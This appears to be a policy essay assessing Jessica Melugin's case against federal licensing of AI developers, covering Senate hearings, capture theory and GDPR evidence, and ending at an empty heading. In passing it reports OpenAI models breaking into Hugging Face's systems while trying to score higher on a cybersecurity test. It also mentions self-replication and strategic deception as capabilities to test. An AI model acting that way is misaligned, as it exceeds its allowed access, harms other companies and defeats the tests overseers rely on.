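# Jessica Melugin's case against federal licensing of AI models and developers

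## What did Altman and the senators propose in 2023, and how did Melugin respond?

Under federal licensing of artificial intelligence (AI), a developer would need the US government's permission to train or release certain AI models, and the government could revoke it. The idea gained attention in Washington on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recommended it to a Senate subcommittee. Jessica Melugin, a technology policy analyst, published an objection the same day. She argued that such rules suit the leading companies, that officials lack the foresight to write them, and that markets deal with problems faster.

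Melugin directed the Center for Technology and Innovation at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that favours free markets and light regulation. Her fields there included antitrust, online privacy, telecommunications, net neutrality and AI. She wrote her undergraduate thesis on American antitrust law and the Microsoft trial. She came to AI from competition policy, which may be why competition comes first in her statement. In late November 2026, CEI's staff page described her directorship in the past tense.

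### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Altman; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

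Altman gave the fullest version of his plan when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. He wanted a new agency that would license all work above "a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw licences. He also wanted safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

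Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the licensing threshold would fall. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change over time and would fall as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, such as a model's ability to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, or to help create novel biological agents. Start-ups, open-source projects and researchers working below the threshold would face a lighter framework.

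Altman also told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he did not want licences for what models could do in 2023. He had in mind models approaching artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. This is hard to reconcile with his example of persuasion as a licensing threshold, because he had told Hawley earlier that morning that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns for the coming election. The Washington Examiner (2023) interpreted that threshold as covering ChatGPT itself.

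The written version was looser. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked for "licensing or registration requirements" above the threshold, and for a process in which outside experts would keep the safety standards up to date. (By May 2025 he was asking senators for regulation that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.)

Marcus agreed with Altman about the agency but went further on review. He proposed a safety review, modelled on that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before any release to about 100 million people, and a monitoring body with the power to recall products afterwards. Montgomery disagreed with both men. IBM wanted "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections, rather than for the technology itself. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked her whether there should be a new agency,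 and she answered "I don't think so", but when he asked about licences, she said some tools might "potentially" need one. Later, under friendlier questioning from Cory Booker of New Jersey, she agreed she could imagine the need for a specialised monitoring agency.

The senators did not divide by party. Graham and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, both wanted licences and compared AI to nuclear reactors, which require a licence to build. Booker and Richard Durbin of Illinois were open to an agency. Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a broad field. Blumenthal, who would soon put his name to a licensing scheme, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific staff. Hawley, the most sceptical, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they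 regulate and that he would rather let injured people sue.

### Licences and their neighbours

People at the hearing used the word "license" for several quite different arrangements. The differences matter to Melugin's objection because only some of these arrangements let an official stop a company.

Registration is the mildest measure. The developer tells an authority who it is and what it is building, and can continue without waiting for approval. A test measures what a model can do or how it fails. Developers can test voluntarily, as OpenAI did with help from outside experts for more than six months before it released GPT-4. A bad result does not stop the developer unless a law attaches a consequence to it. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer's claims are true or whether it has met a standard.

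An AI licence is a permission that a developer must hold before it may train or release a given kind of model. A developer that loses its licence has to stop that work. Graham liked this because he thought a company would behave better if it could "actually be taken out of business". Preclearance requires an official body to approve each particular model before its release, so a developer that won approval for its last model can still fail with the next. Marcus's FDA comparison describes preclearance, since the FDA approves drugs one at a time, though he too spoke of what a company must show "to get that license".

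Altman's plan combined most of these. The agency would license the developer, each model would have to pass tests, and auditors would check the results. If the agency made the final decision on whether a model had passed, his plan would amount to preclearance as well as licensing. Listeners understood the plan differently. The law firm Pillsbury's summary for clients described an agency that would license AI programs, not the companies that make them.

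### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Four months later, on 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a one-page outline for a law, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by lawyers at Covington. Under the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

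The senators' proposal covered more models than Altman's. He had said that the models then available did not need licences, but the senators gave one of them as an example of a model that would. Applicants would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting harmful incidents. The licensing body could audit them, and state attorneys general might share enforcement. The outline also addresses both of Hawley's complaints from May. It would give injured people a right to sue, and it would put the body's staff under strict conflict-of-interest rules "to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns".

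Hawley and Blumenthal's framework switches between "register" and "license" and does not specify when the licensing body could refuse an applicant. It also sets no threshold for which systems need a license, and even the Center for AI Policy, which supported the framework, asked for specific criteria in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. Anna Lenhart, a former leader of IBM's AI ethics work, welcomed the outline but doubted that one body could have the expertise to oversee everything from self-driving cars to housing. "That's where I get a bit stuck on the licensing regime idea," she told WIRED in *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023).

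Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. The subcommittee held a hearing on 12 September, with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the witnesses. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the outline as proposed but not enacted in *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). On 29 September 2025, the two senators introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which went to the Commerce Committee. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to which developers of advanced AI must submit information, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). No model could go on the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced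 AI systems going to market* (2025). This requirement is closer to preclearance than to a licence because it applies to the model rather than the company.

In September 2026 the pair were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The same week, Stan (2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the government block releases, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

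### Melugin's statement

Melugin's statement came before all of this, so it responds to the hearing itself. CEI published it on 16 May under a headline warning that "one-size-fits-all" regulation would hamper innovation and invite rent seeking. In three short paragraphs, it makes five claims without giving evidence for any of them. This is normal for a press statement, but each claim needs checking against other sources.

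Melugin wrote that industry leaders like and often ask for "regulation that keeps up-and-coming ...". This is a popular form of the theory of regulatory capture, which holds that regulators come to serve the firms they oversee. Durbin said the same morning that he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He took it as a good sign, while Melugin saw a familiar tactic. The transcript offers some support for her view. Altman told Booker that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this had benefits as well as dangers, since the government would have fewer companies to watch. But when Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman warned of a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller firm could not, and Marcus gave the same warning more bluntly. The established companies also disagreed about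 the agency, which IBM opposed. Melugin's statement does not mention the threshold that Altman proposed to protect small firms.

Melugin next claims that the legislators have "absolutely no idea" how AI works. This is too strong, since Chris Coons of Delaware, for example, asked a competent question at the hearing about training a model on a written set of principles. But several senators shared her worry about Congress. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members do not understand AI and might regulate it anyway, and Welch thought it impossible for Congress to keep up with technology. Unlike Melugin, Welch concluded that Congress should therefore hand the job to a specialist agency. To answer him, her objection must also apply to the agency's experts. She extends it to them only in a closing joke that there is no benevolent, all-knowing ruler to write perfect rules, and that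 such a ruler would surely not be "a member of Congress or a federal bureaucrat".

Melugin's argument depends more on her claim about foresight. She wrote that AI will bring unpredictable challenges, and that the belief that officials can anticipate and avoid them through "one-size-fits-all" regulation and licensing "flies in the face of regulatory history", though she did not say which history she meant. Altman accepted the same premise in his written testimony, telling the Senate that OpenAI could not anticipate every use, abuse or failure of its technology. He inferred that companies should release models gradually and that standards should be easy to revise. The phrase "one-size-fits-all" is harder to defend if it means that every developer would face the same rules, because Altman's plan would have sorted them by capability. It fits better as a complaint about having a single regulator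 for hospitals, cars and chatbots, which is close to the doubt Lenhart raised in September.

Melugin then claims that technology will outpace regulation and that the private sector will respond to problems "better and faster". Few people at the hearing would have disputed her point about speed, but whether the private sector responds better is contested. OpenAI's months of testing on GPT-4 count in her favour. Against her, Marcus noted that Microsoft did not withdraw its chatbot, known as Sydney, when it behaved erratically in early 2023 and urged a New York Times journalist to divorce. He said that this had pushed him from technical writing into policy.

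Her last claim is that regulation of AI will come with "rent seeking, crony capitalism and political motives". Rent seeking means trying to gain income through political favour instead of through better or cheaper products. Unlike her opening claim about why companies ask for rules, this one concerns what happens once the rules exist, when every exemption and threshold is worth lobbying over and officials have favours to give. Hawley's remarks about captured agencies support a similar concern, but he later co-authored a licensing plan. That plan's conflict-of-interest rules would bind the regulator's staff but would not address lobbying in Congress over who needs a licence.

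Melugin concedes that AI raises problems, and calls intellectual property and privacy the "more obvious" ones. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had pressed Altman on both that day, asking how OpenAI would pay musicians whose songs had trained its models. Melugin proposes no remedy for either. More important for the argument over licensing, she does not mention the dangers that Altman gave as his reason for wanting licences, such as help with biological weapons or a model that copies itself out of human control. The omission will matter little to readers who think those dangers are remote, but readers who take them seriously will find the claim that companies will respond quickly to problems hardest to accept here, because some of these harms could not be undone.

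Others also criticised the proposal that week. BigDATAwire (2023) reported disdain from some AI experts and applause from others. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, another free-market research group, told the Washington Examiner that start-ups "may not have time or cash" for the legal process, and that licences could severely limit open-source developers. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who also used the phrase "one-size-fits-all", said that AI in healthcare differs from AI in transport and that a general regulator will not understand either industry. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, objected mainly to the haste and judged that Altman's plan "isn't ready for prime time". A careful drafter could try to meet these complaints with exemptions, sector rules or more time. Melugin's objection is broader,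 and better drafting would not answer it, because she objects to federal regulators as such.

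## Would licensing protect the established AI companies?

Melugin's statement of 16 May 2023 gave the conclusion of an economic argument without its steps. The argument is that licensing reduces competition, and with it innovation, for three reasons. Much of the cost of complying with a licensing law is fixed, so it weighs more on a small firm than on a large one. Incumbents, the firms already established in a market, help to write the rules. A regulator can also shut a rival out of the market by refusing it a licence.

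At a House hearing on 2 April 2025, Melugin made part of the argument that regulation protects established companies. She said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, had hurt "the little guy" most, according to the official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Market leaders might have the resources to comply, she said, but nobody knows what someone is building in a garage. She also said that companies with "a seat at the table" might be able to make such rules work. She was discussing European regulation, though, and did not apply the point to AI licences. Her August 2023 op-ed, *We need to avoid a ‘ready, fire, aim!’ approach to AI regulation*, argued from foresight and cost and did not discuss incumbents, so the fuller case that licensing would protect them has to come from other people.

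### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, contributed most to the theory of regulatory capture. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that industries often seek regulation, and that it then works mainly for their benefit. Keeping new firms out is one of the most valuable favours a government can do for an industry. Incumbents lobby harder over such a rule than customers do, because each incumbent gains a lot from it while each customer loses only a little and has small reason to follow the matter. David Pearce, who once coordinated legislation for Louisiana regulators, draws on Stigler in the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman got caught trespassing. His defense? ‘Please give me a monopoly’* (2026) to argue that sophisticated firms often invite regulation for this reason.

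Rent seeking causes a second loss. If protection from rivals is worth money, firms will spend money to get it, and that spending produces nothing customers want. The economist Gordon Tullock made this point in 1967, before the term "rent seeking" existed.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained why such rules can win broad support. In his example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition for a day. Yandle applied the idea to Altman in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. Altman's warnings about safety make him a Baptist, and Yandle acknowledges that he may be sincere. But OpenAI would also gain a first-mover advantage if it helped set the standards for everyone else, which makes Altman a potential bootlegger too.

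Yandle's version is easier to defend than Melugin's remark that industry leaders like rules that keep competitors "at bay", because it does not require knowing what Altman wanted. Patrick Hedger of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns for smaller government, made a similar point in Fox Business' *Should AI development require a license?*. Altman reportedly held no shares in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary at the time, but Hedger said that even if Altman's motives were "purely noble", large companies able to comply with a licensing regime would take advantage of it.

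### Fixed costs and the threshold

To illustrate the first step, suppose a licence costs any developer $5 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork. One firm has annual revenue of $10 million and another has $10 billion.

| Rule | Cost to the small firm | Cost to the large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer needs a licence | 50% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |
| Threshold, with the small firm below it | Nothing | 0.05% of revenue |
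| Threshold, after the small firm has grown to $100 million and crossed it | 5% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |

Relative to revenue, the small firm's burden is a thousand times the large firm's if there is no threshold. A threshold gives the small firm an advantage until the firm reaches it, after which its relative burden is a hundred times the large firm's.

Altman answered the charge of capture by pointing to the threshold he had proposed to the Senate. "Regulatory capture is bad," he wrote that week, and "we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold." He called open-source models and small start-ups "obviously important".

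Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the most developed case for licensing two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk work, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also suggested that government could subsidise smaller organisations' compliance costs. In the example above, a grant of $5 million would remove the difference. Both Altman and Anderljung's group were answering a charge that many people made that spring, and neither mentioned Melugin.

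The threshold works well for hobbyists, university researchers and most start-ups. It does less for the firm that incumbents have most reason to fear, the one about to match their best model, because that firm is close to the threshold or already over it. A capability threshold also depends on the model, not the developer's revenue, so a small company with an unusually good model could cross it while its revenue is still $10 million and face the full 50%.

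Thresholds also change, and Altman expected his to fall as algorithms improved. Anderljung and colleagues call the frontier "a dynamic category" and warn of "regulatory creep", in which officials keep adding to the list of dangerous capabilities until the rules overburden developers. The list could also shrink if society gets better at defending itself. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by novelty, for example as models trained with more computing power than any already in use. This would be easier on challengers, since a firm that was only catching up would need no licence. But it could be a poor rule for safety, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous when a similar model already exists.

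The cost may matter less than the example suggests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, told the same House hearing that at least 49 American AI start-ups had each raised more than $100 million in 2024. A $5 million cost would be less than 5% of what each raised that year. These firms would probably worry more about delay, since an incumbent can keep selling its existing model while a challenger waits for permission.

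### Who writes the rules, and who can be refused

The claim that incumbents help write the rules has support well beyond free-market circles. The AI Now Institute, a research group highly critical of large technology companies, says in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that industry players such as Scale AI set or helped set many safety standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Four reasons why the OpenAI CEO would lobby for more regulation* predicted that lawmakers would ask Altman how to draft the law and that the new agency would hire from OpenAI. Senator Kennedy had already raised the idea of Altman running the agency.

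*Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although the paper notes that their employers did not necessarily endorse it. The paper warns that a regulator without its own expertise depends on what companies tell it, and that even an expert regulator can increase incumbents' power. Its proposed remedies include independent advisers, a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, rotation of staff, and a waiting period before former officials can work for the companies they regulated. These are sensible precautions, but much of the knowledge about frontier models would still be inside the companies that build them.

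Exclusion is the most serious of the three steps, because a subsidy cannot compensate a firm that is not allowed to operate. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute said in Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Debate Artificial Intelligence Licensing Legislation* (2023) that licensing can divide developers into those who may play and those who may not. Clem Delangue, head of the start-up Hugging Face, wrote that licences to train models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few", as Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* reported. (Delangue had interests of his own, since Hugging Face hosts open-source models.)

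Supporters of licensing reply that licences need not be limited in number. At the Aspen speaker's event, Aalok Mehta of OpenAI defended licensing as a way to ensure that developers adopt safety practices. Under the scheme in Anderljung and colleagues, any developer that met the safety standards would receive a licence to deploy its model. Driving licences work this way, so everyone who qualifies can get one, whereas some cities cap the number of taxi permits, which keeps out some qualified drivers.

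How well this reply works depends on how clear the standards are. The same paper says that existing tests for dangerous capabilities are at an early stage, and it calls for tests that rely less on the evaluator's judgement. Until such tests exist, officials would have discretion, and companies would have a reason to lobby over how they use it. For safety, one of the proposed standards would also bar large jumps in capability, perhaps by limiting computing power to some multiple of the amount used for the biggest model known to be safe. That rule would also stop a newcomer from getting far ahead of existing companies in a single step.

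Anderljung's group accept that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies. They want governments to support wide access to low-risk systems and to have powers against abuse of market dominance, which would mean more of the competition enforcement that Melugin opposes. One can share her suspicion of licences without sharing her wider view of regulation. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls for a dedicated AI regulator but describes licensing as "impractical and anti-competitive".

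### What happened to apps after the GDPR

No country has tested this directly, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of regulation. Melugin's example was the GDPR, but she named no study of it. One of the largest is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022). It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019, and compared the market before and after the law took effect in May 2018.

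Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The fall in new apps matters more, because most of the apps that disappeared had few users, while nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed. The number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that many of the missing apps would have been popular. The researchers used an economic model to estimate that consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, fell by 32% in the long run.

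They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The GDPR covers any firm that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever the firm is, so the researchers could hardly find apps that the law didn't affect. A 2022 response from the University of Oxford argues that the study therefore probably overestimates how many exits the GDPR caused, and that other changes in the Play Store may explain them better. Changes at Google seem less likely to explain the fall in new apps, because Apple's store also had about half as many, but something else could have affected both stores.

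Even if the numbers are right, they apply only partly to AI licences. The GDPR requires no licence, so the study cannot measure the effect of waiting for approval or being refused. The GDPR applied to developers of every size, including tiny ones, which makes it closest to the example without a threshold. It also restricted targeted advertising, so some developers lost revenue on top of paying more to comply. One person can build an app as a side project, while a frontier model needs expensive computers and a large staff. The study counts apps but does not show that big companies gained at small ones' expense, so it supports Melugin's point about lost innovation better than her point about "the little guy". It also does not measure any benefit from better privacy.

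### Melugin's testimony of April 2025

The House hearing where Melugin brought up the GDPR was about antitrust. Her written *Testimony before House Judiciary Subcommittee* described competition in AI as strong. OpenAI was a newcomer when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it still led the biggest technology companies in users at the time of the hearing. Those companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI that year, which she said is not how "entrenched monopolists" behave. Open-source models let small firms build on other people's work. She considered premature antitrust action among the greatest threats to American competitiveness.

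Melugin describes the AI market as wide open, but fears that licensing would entrench incumbents. These positions are compatible because her fear is about what a rule would do to a market that is open now. If the market were already closed, a licence would have little competition left to destroy. OpenAI's history supports her argument, since it overtook much larger companies without needing anyone's permission.

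Other parts of the testimony are harder to reconcile with Melugin's concern for small firms, which is much stronger when the threat comes from a regulator than from a buyer. Spending of $300 billion may show that the largest companies feel threatened, but it also makes competing with them more expensive. Melugin wanted regulators to be less hostile to mergers, arguing that many start-ups get early funding because investors expect a large company to buy them. That may be true, but each purchase also removes a possible competitor.

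Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, gave the opposing view at the same hearing. An FTC staff report that January had examined three partnerships between leading AI developers and big cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The contracts required each developer to spend much of its partner's investment on that partner's services. Bedoya feared that such deals give cloud companies a reason to limit other start-ups' access, and he quoted an internal document in which one company admitted being "unable to serve a growing number of startups". Jerrold Nadler, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that "just a few entrenched companies" controlled the technology.

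Chilson countered that 11 developers around the world had produced models at GPT-4's level in 2024. He and Bedoya could both be right, because Chilson was counting models and Bedoya was looking at the chips and data centres that models need. If Bedoya is right, the market can concentrate even without licensing, so blocking a licensing law would not be enough to keep it open. Licensing could still make entry harder, because a start-up that already struggles to rent chips would also have to get a licence.

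### What Altman's changes of position say about motive

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI would be. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had earlier defended licensing by comparing it to a driving test, agreed and warned that pre-approval would slow innovation.

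Altman's change of position counts against the idea that he wanted licences to keep rivals out. OpenAI was far better established in 2025, when more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so it had more to protect and could more easily have paid for compliance. If he had wanted a barrier to entry, licensing should have appealed to him more by then. Although Cruz's question was loaded and Altman still told another senator that he favoured regulation based on risk, his position had changed, since the plan he gave the Senate in 2023 included tests that a model must pass before release.

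Self-interest can explain Altman's later opposition to regulation in other ways. The Trump administration disliked AI regulation, competition with China dominated the hearing, and prior approval would have slowed OpenAI's own releases. The company had also changed. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reported that half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the previous summer. But a theory that uses self-interest to explain both a request for regulation and opposition to it does little to explain why Altman made the request in 2023.

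Altman's position shifted again in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he told a podcast "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for the new capabilities. Pearce's August column interpreted this as a bid for protection and argued that the resulting rules would entrench the current competitors. Critics have made the same charge against Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to a Washington Examiner column.

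Some evidence from that summer counts against Pearce. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI paused its own training, and a pause that binds only OpenAI gives its rivals time to catch up. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. A request from several competitors' staff is unlikely to be one company's plot, though Yandle would point out that competitors can also form a cartel.

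OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) quotes Altman admitting to "some missteps as a company". A firm in that position may want to reassure investors and customers, which is a selfish motive but different from wanting to shut out rivals.

Altman did not ask for licences in his remark about pacing. He and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, have separately called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reported. A slowdown could hurt OpenAI if it applied only to the most advanced developers, because smaller rivals could catch up, but it would keep the leading companies ahead if every developer had to stop where it was.

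## Can regulators foresee AI's dangers, or do companies respond better?

In her Fox News op-ed of 25 August 2023, Melugin warned against a "ready, fire, aim" approach to AI. She opposed early regulation of AI and a new federal AI agency. The op-ed does not mention licences, but most licensing schemes would involve both. Her main reason is that officials cannot know in advance what will go wrong, while companies and their customers find out by experience.

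### Melugin's argument in 2023 and 2026

Melugin responded to the industry insiders who had asked for a pause in AI development by writing that expertise in a field does not make anyone proficient in "the perils of regulation". She listed common fears about AI, from lost jobs to a threat to humanity's existence, and said people had already lived with all of them in other contexts. Before regulating, she wanted proof of an actual market failure, which occurs when buyers and sellers acting in their own interest leave society worse off than it could be. Pollution is the standard example, because much of the harm falls on people who took no part in the sale.

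Melugin dealt with most of the fears in a sentence each. She argued that AI would create jobs as well as remove them, that companies and legislatures were already working on privacy, and that human oversight could probably handle autonomous weapons. She thought it too early to worry about existential threats and added that "assumedly, we'll have learned more about safeguards" by the time they are an immediate concern. She gave no reason for this forecast.

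Melugin counted 435 federal regulatory agencies and found it hard to believe that they lacked the authority to deal with whatever problems arose. She also doubted that one more agency could have enough expertise in a technology used in so many industries. A CEI colleague estimated that existing federal regulation costs $1.927 trillion, or 8% of GDP, though that figure leaves out the benefits.

Melugin's main point in the op-ed is that politicians and regulators "are not psychic". She wrote that only "trial and error in the marketplace" can show which uses of AI will succeed and which will need rules. She argued that acting too early could prevent AI-assisted medicine from saving lives. The United States could also lose its lead, since hostile countries would not follow American restrictions. She closed by asking lawmakers to identify an actual problem, weigh the trade-offs, and consider how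 likely the law is to solve it.

In June 2026 Melugin made a similar case on Chicago radio, in reply to an essay by Senator Hawley. According to Chicago's Morning Answer's summary, *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, she accepted that his worries were real but said that politicians oversell their ability to foresee the future and eliminate risk. She also said that anyone who worries about Elon Musk being in charge of AI should worry more about the Chinese Communist Party.

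She also cited a new example of corporate caution: Anthropic had given its latest model to about 200 organisations before the public could use it, so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems. When users asked about bioweapons or software exploits, Anthropic's guardrails redirected them to an older version. Melugin said companies have both moral and commercial reasons to take such steps.

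Melugin argues that officials lack the necessary knowledge, that rules lag behind the technology, and that the need to keep customers and a good reputation makes companies careful. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### What a regulator would need to know

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument of this kind in 1945, against central planning. He held that no planner could collect the scattered knowledge people use when they buy and sell. A licensing body would have a narrower task than Hayek's planner. It would need to judge whether a developer can keep a dangerous model under control, but not to predict which AI products people will want.

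The Center for AI Policy said such a body would examine a model's technical safeguards, including how well they work and where they fail. It would also ask which parts of the model the developer intends to share, with whom, and how the developer prevents unauthorised access. Developers would have to supply analyses of the model's ability to write malware, design bioweapons, replicate on its own and deceive people strategically. Models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection, would get quick approval.

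Most of this involves inspecting a model that already exists, so it requires good tests but less foresight than Melugin suggests. The Center for AI Policy agrees with her that AI's future abilities are unpredictable, and says that even leading companies struggle to forecast when new skills will emerge. But it sees this unpredictability as a reason for oversight, whereas Melugin would wait.

Brad Smith of Microsoft defended licensing at the Senate hearing of 12 September 2023. "You can't drive a car until you get a license", he said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. He also compared a future "GPT-12" to a new Boeing aircraft, which officials certify before an airline can buy it, as KUOW, a Seattle radio station, reported. Both comparisons make approval before use sound ordinary, but driving examiners know what good driving looks like, and aviation officials have decades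 of crash investigations to draw on. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the government must define the harms it wants AI firms to prevent before it can license them. It suggests starting from a public database of AI incidents, which would let officials learn from trial and error too.

Smith partly agreed with Melugin about existing agencies. He called licensing "indispensable" for certain high-risk cases but insufficient on its own, and he did not want to move drug approvals from the FDA to an AI regulator. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Blumenthal answered at the hearing that general safety laws have never removed the need for specific rules on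 cars or medical devices. Most agencies oversee an industry or a use, which is a difficulty for Melugin because a general-purpose model can be dangerous in a laboratory, before anyone has decided what to use it for.

Drug approval is a more detailed precedent. The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA gets its power from controlling entry to the market, because a company cannot sell a drug without the agency's approval. That control probably also helps the FDA learn about drugs, since a company that needs approval has a strong reason to hand over its data.

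AI Now also found serious problems in copying the FDA model. Drug companies know when they are marketing a drug, but it is less clear who is in the AI market. Counting every company that builds an AI system for its own use would include Walmart. A threshold based on computing power would be clearer, but the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, 10²⁶ operations, was slightly too high to cover even the largest model then in use. Industry fees also pay for about 65% of the FDA's work, by one 2022 estimate, and the agency negotiates with companies over how to spend the money. An AI regulator with the same arrangement would be more exposed to regulatory capture.

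### Slow rules and irreversible harm

Melugin's claim about speed has held up well for Congress. Blumenthal and Hawley were still waiting for a vote three years after they published their framework. Agencies can write rules faster than Congress can pass laws, but the Supreme Court made rulemaking harder in June 2024, when it ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. AI Now advises Congress to give any new AI regulator express power to interpret its own statute, because a law flexible enough for AI will contain unclear terms that companies can challenge.

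Company rules go out of date too. OpenAI wrote most of its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that governs its riskiest models, in December 2023. By August 2026 the company considered it obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI could rewrite its policy within weeks, which supports Melugin's view that companies adapt faster than regulators, but it did so only after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

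Supporters of licensing draw the opposite conclusion from the speed of AI's development. Blumenthal said at the September hearing that Congress had waited too long on social media, and that AI would be even harder to contain once it was out. Trial and error works when people can recover from the error, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. Smith told the senators that the company had dealt with Sydney's strange behaviour quickly, and the harm was small. Nobody could correct an engineered pandemic in the same way.

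To apply Melugin's own cost-benefit test with invented numbers, suppose that a model would bring benefits of $10 billion a year, that a safety review would delay it by three months, and that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The delay would cost about $2.5 billion, so the review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The answer therefore depends on a small probability that nobody can measure well. Melugin's demand for "proof of actual problems" does not help much, because the proof might be the disaster itself. But her suspicion of "doomsday predictions" is partly justified, since anyone can defend almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. Test results and near misses are better evidence to rely on than either such predictions or proof that might come only with the disaster.

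Melugin's point about China matters because a delay in America prevents less harm if a foreign developer releases a similar model anyway. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the same hearing that other countries would develop AI with or without American components. Nvidia sells chips abroad, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The Center for AI Policy warns that a reckless America could lose the race "to AI itself". It wants to combine licensing with tighter export controls on chips, which would give American developers more time to be careful if the controls work.

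### Do customers and reputation keep companies careful?

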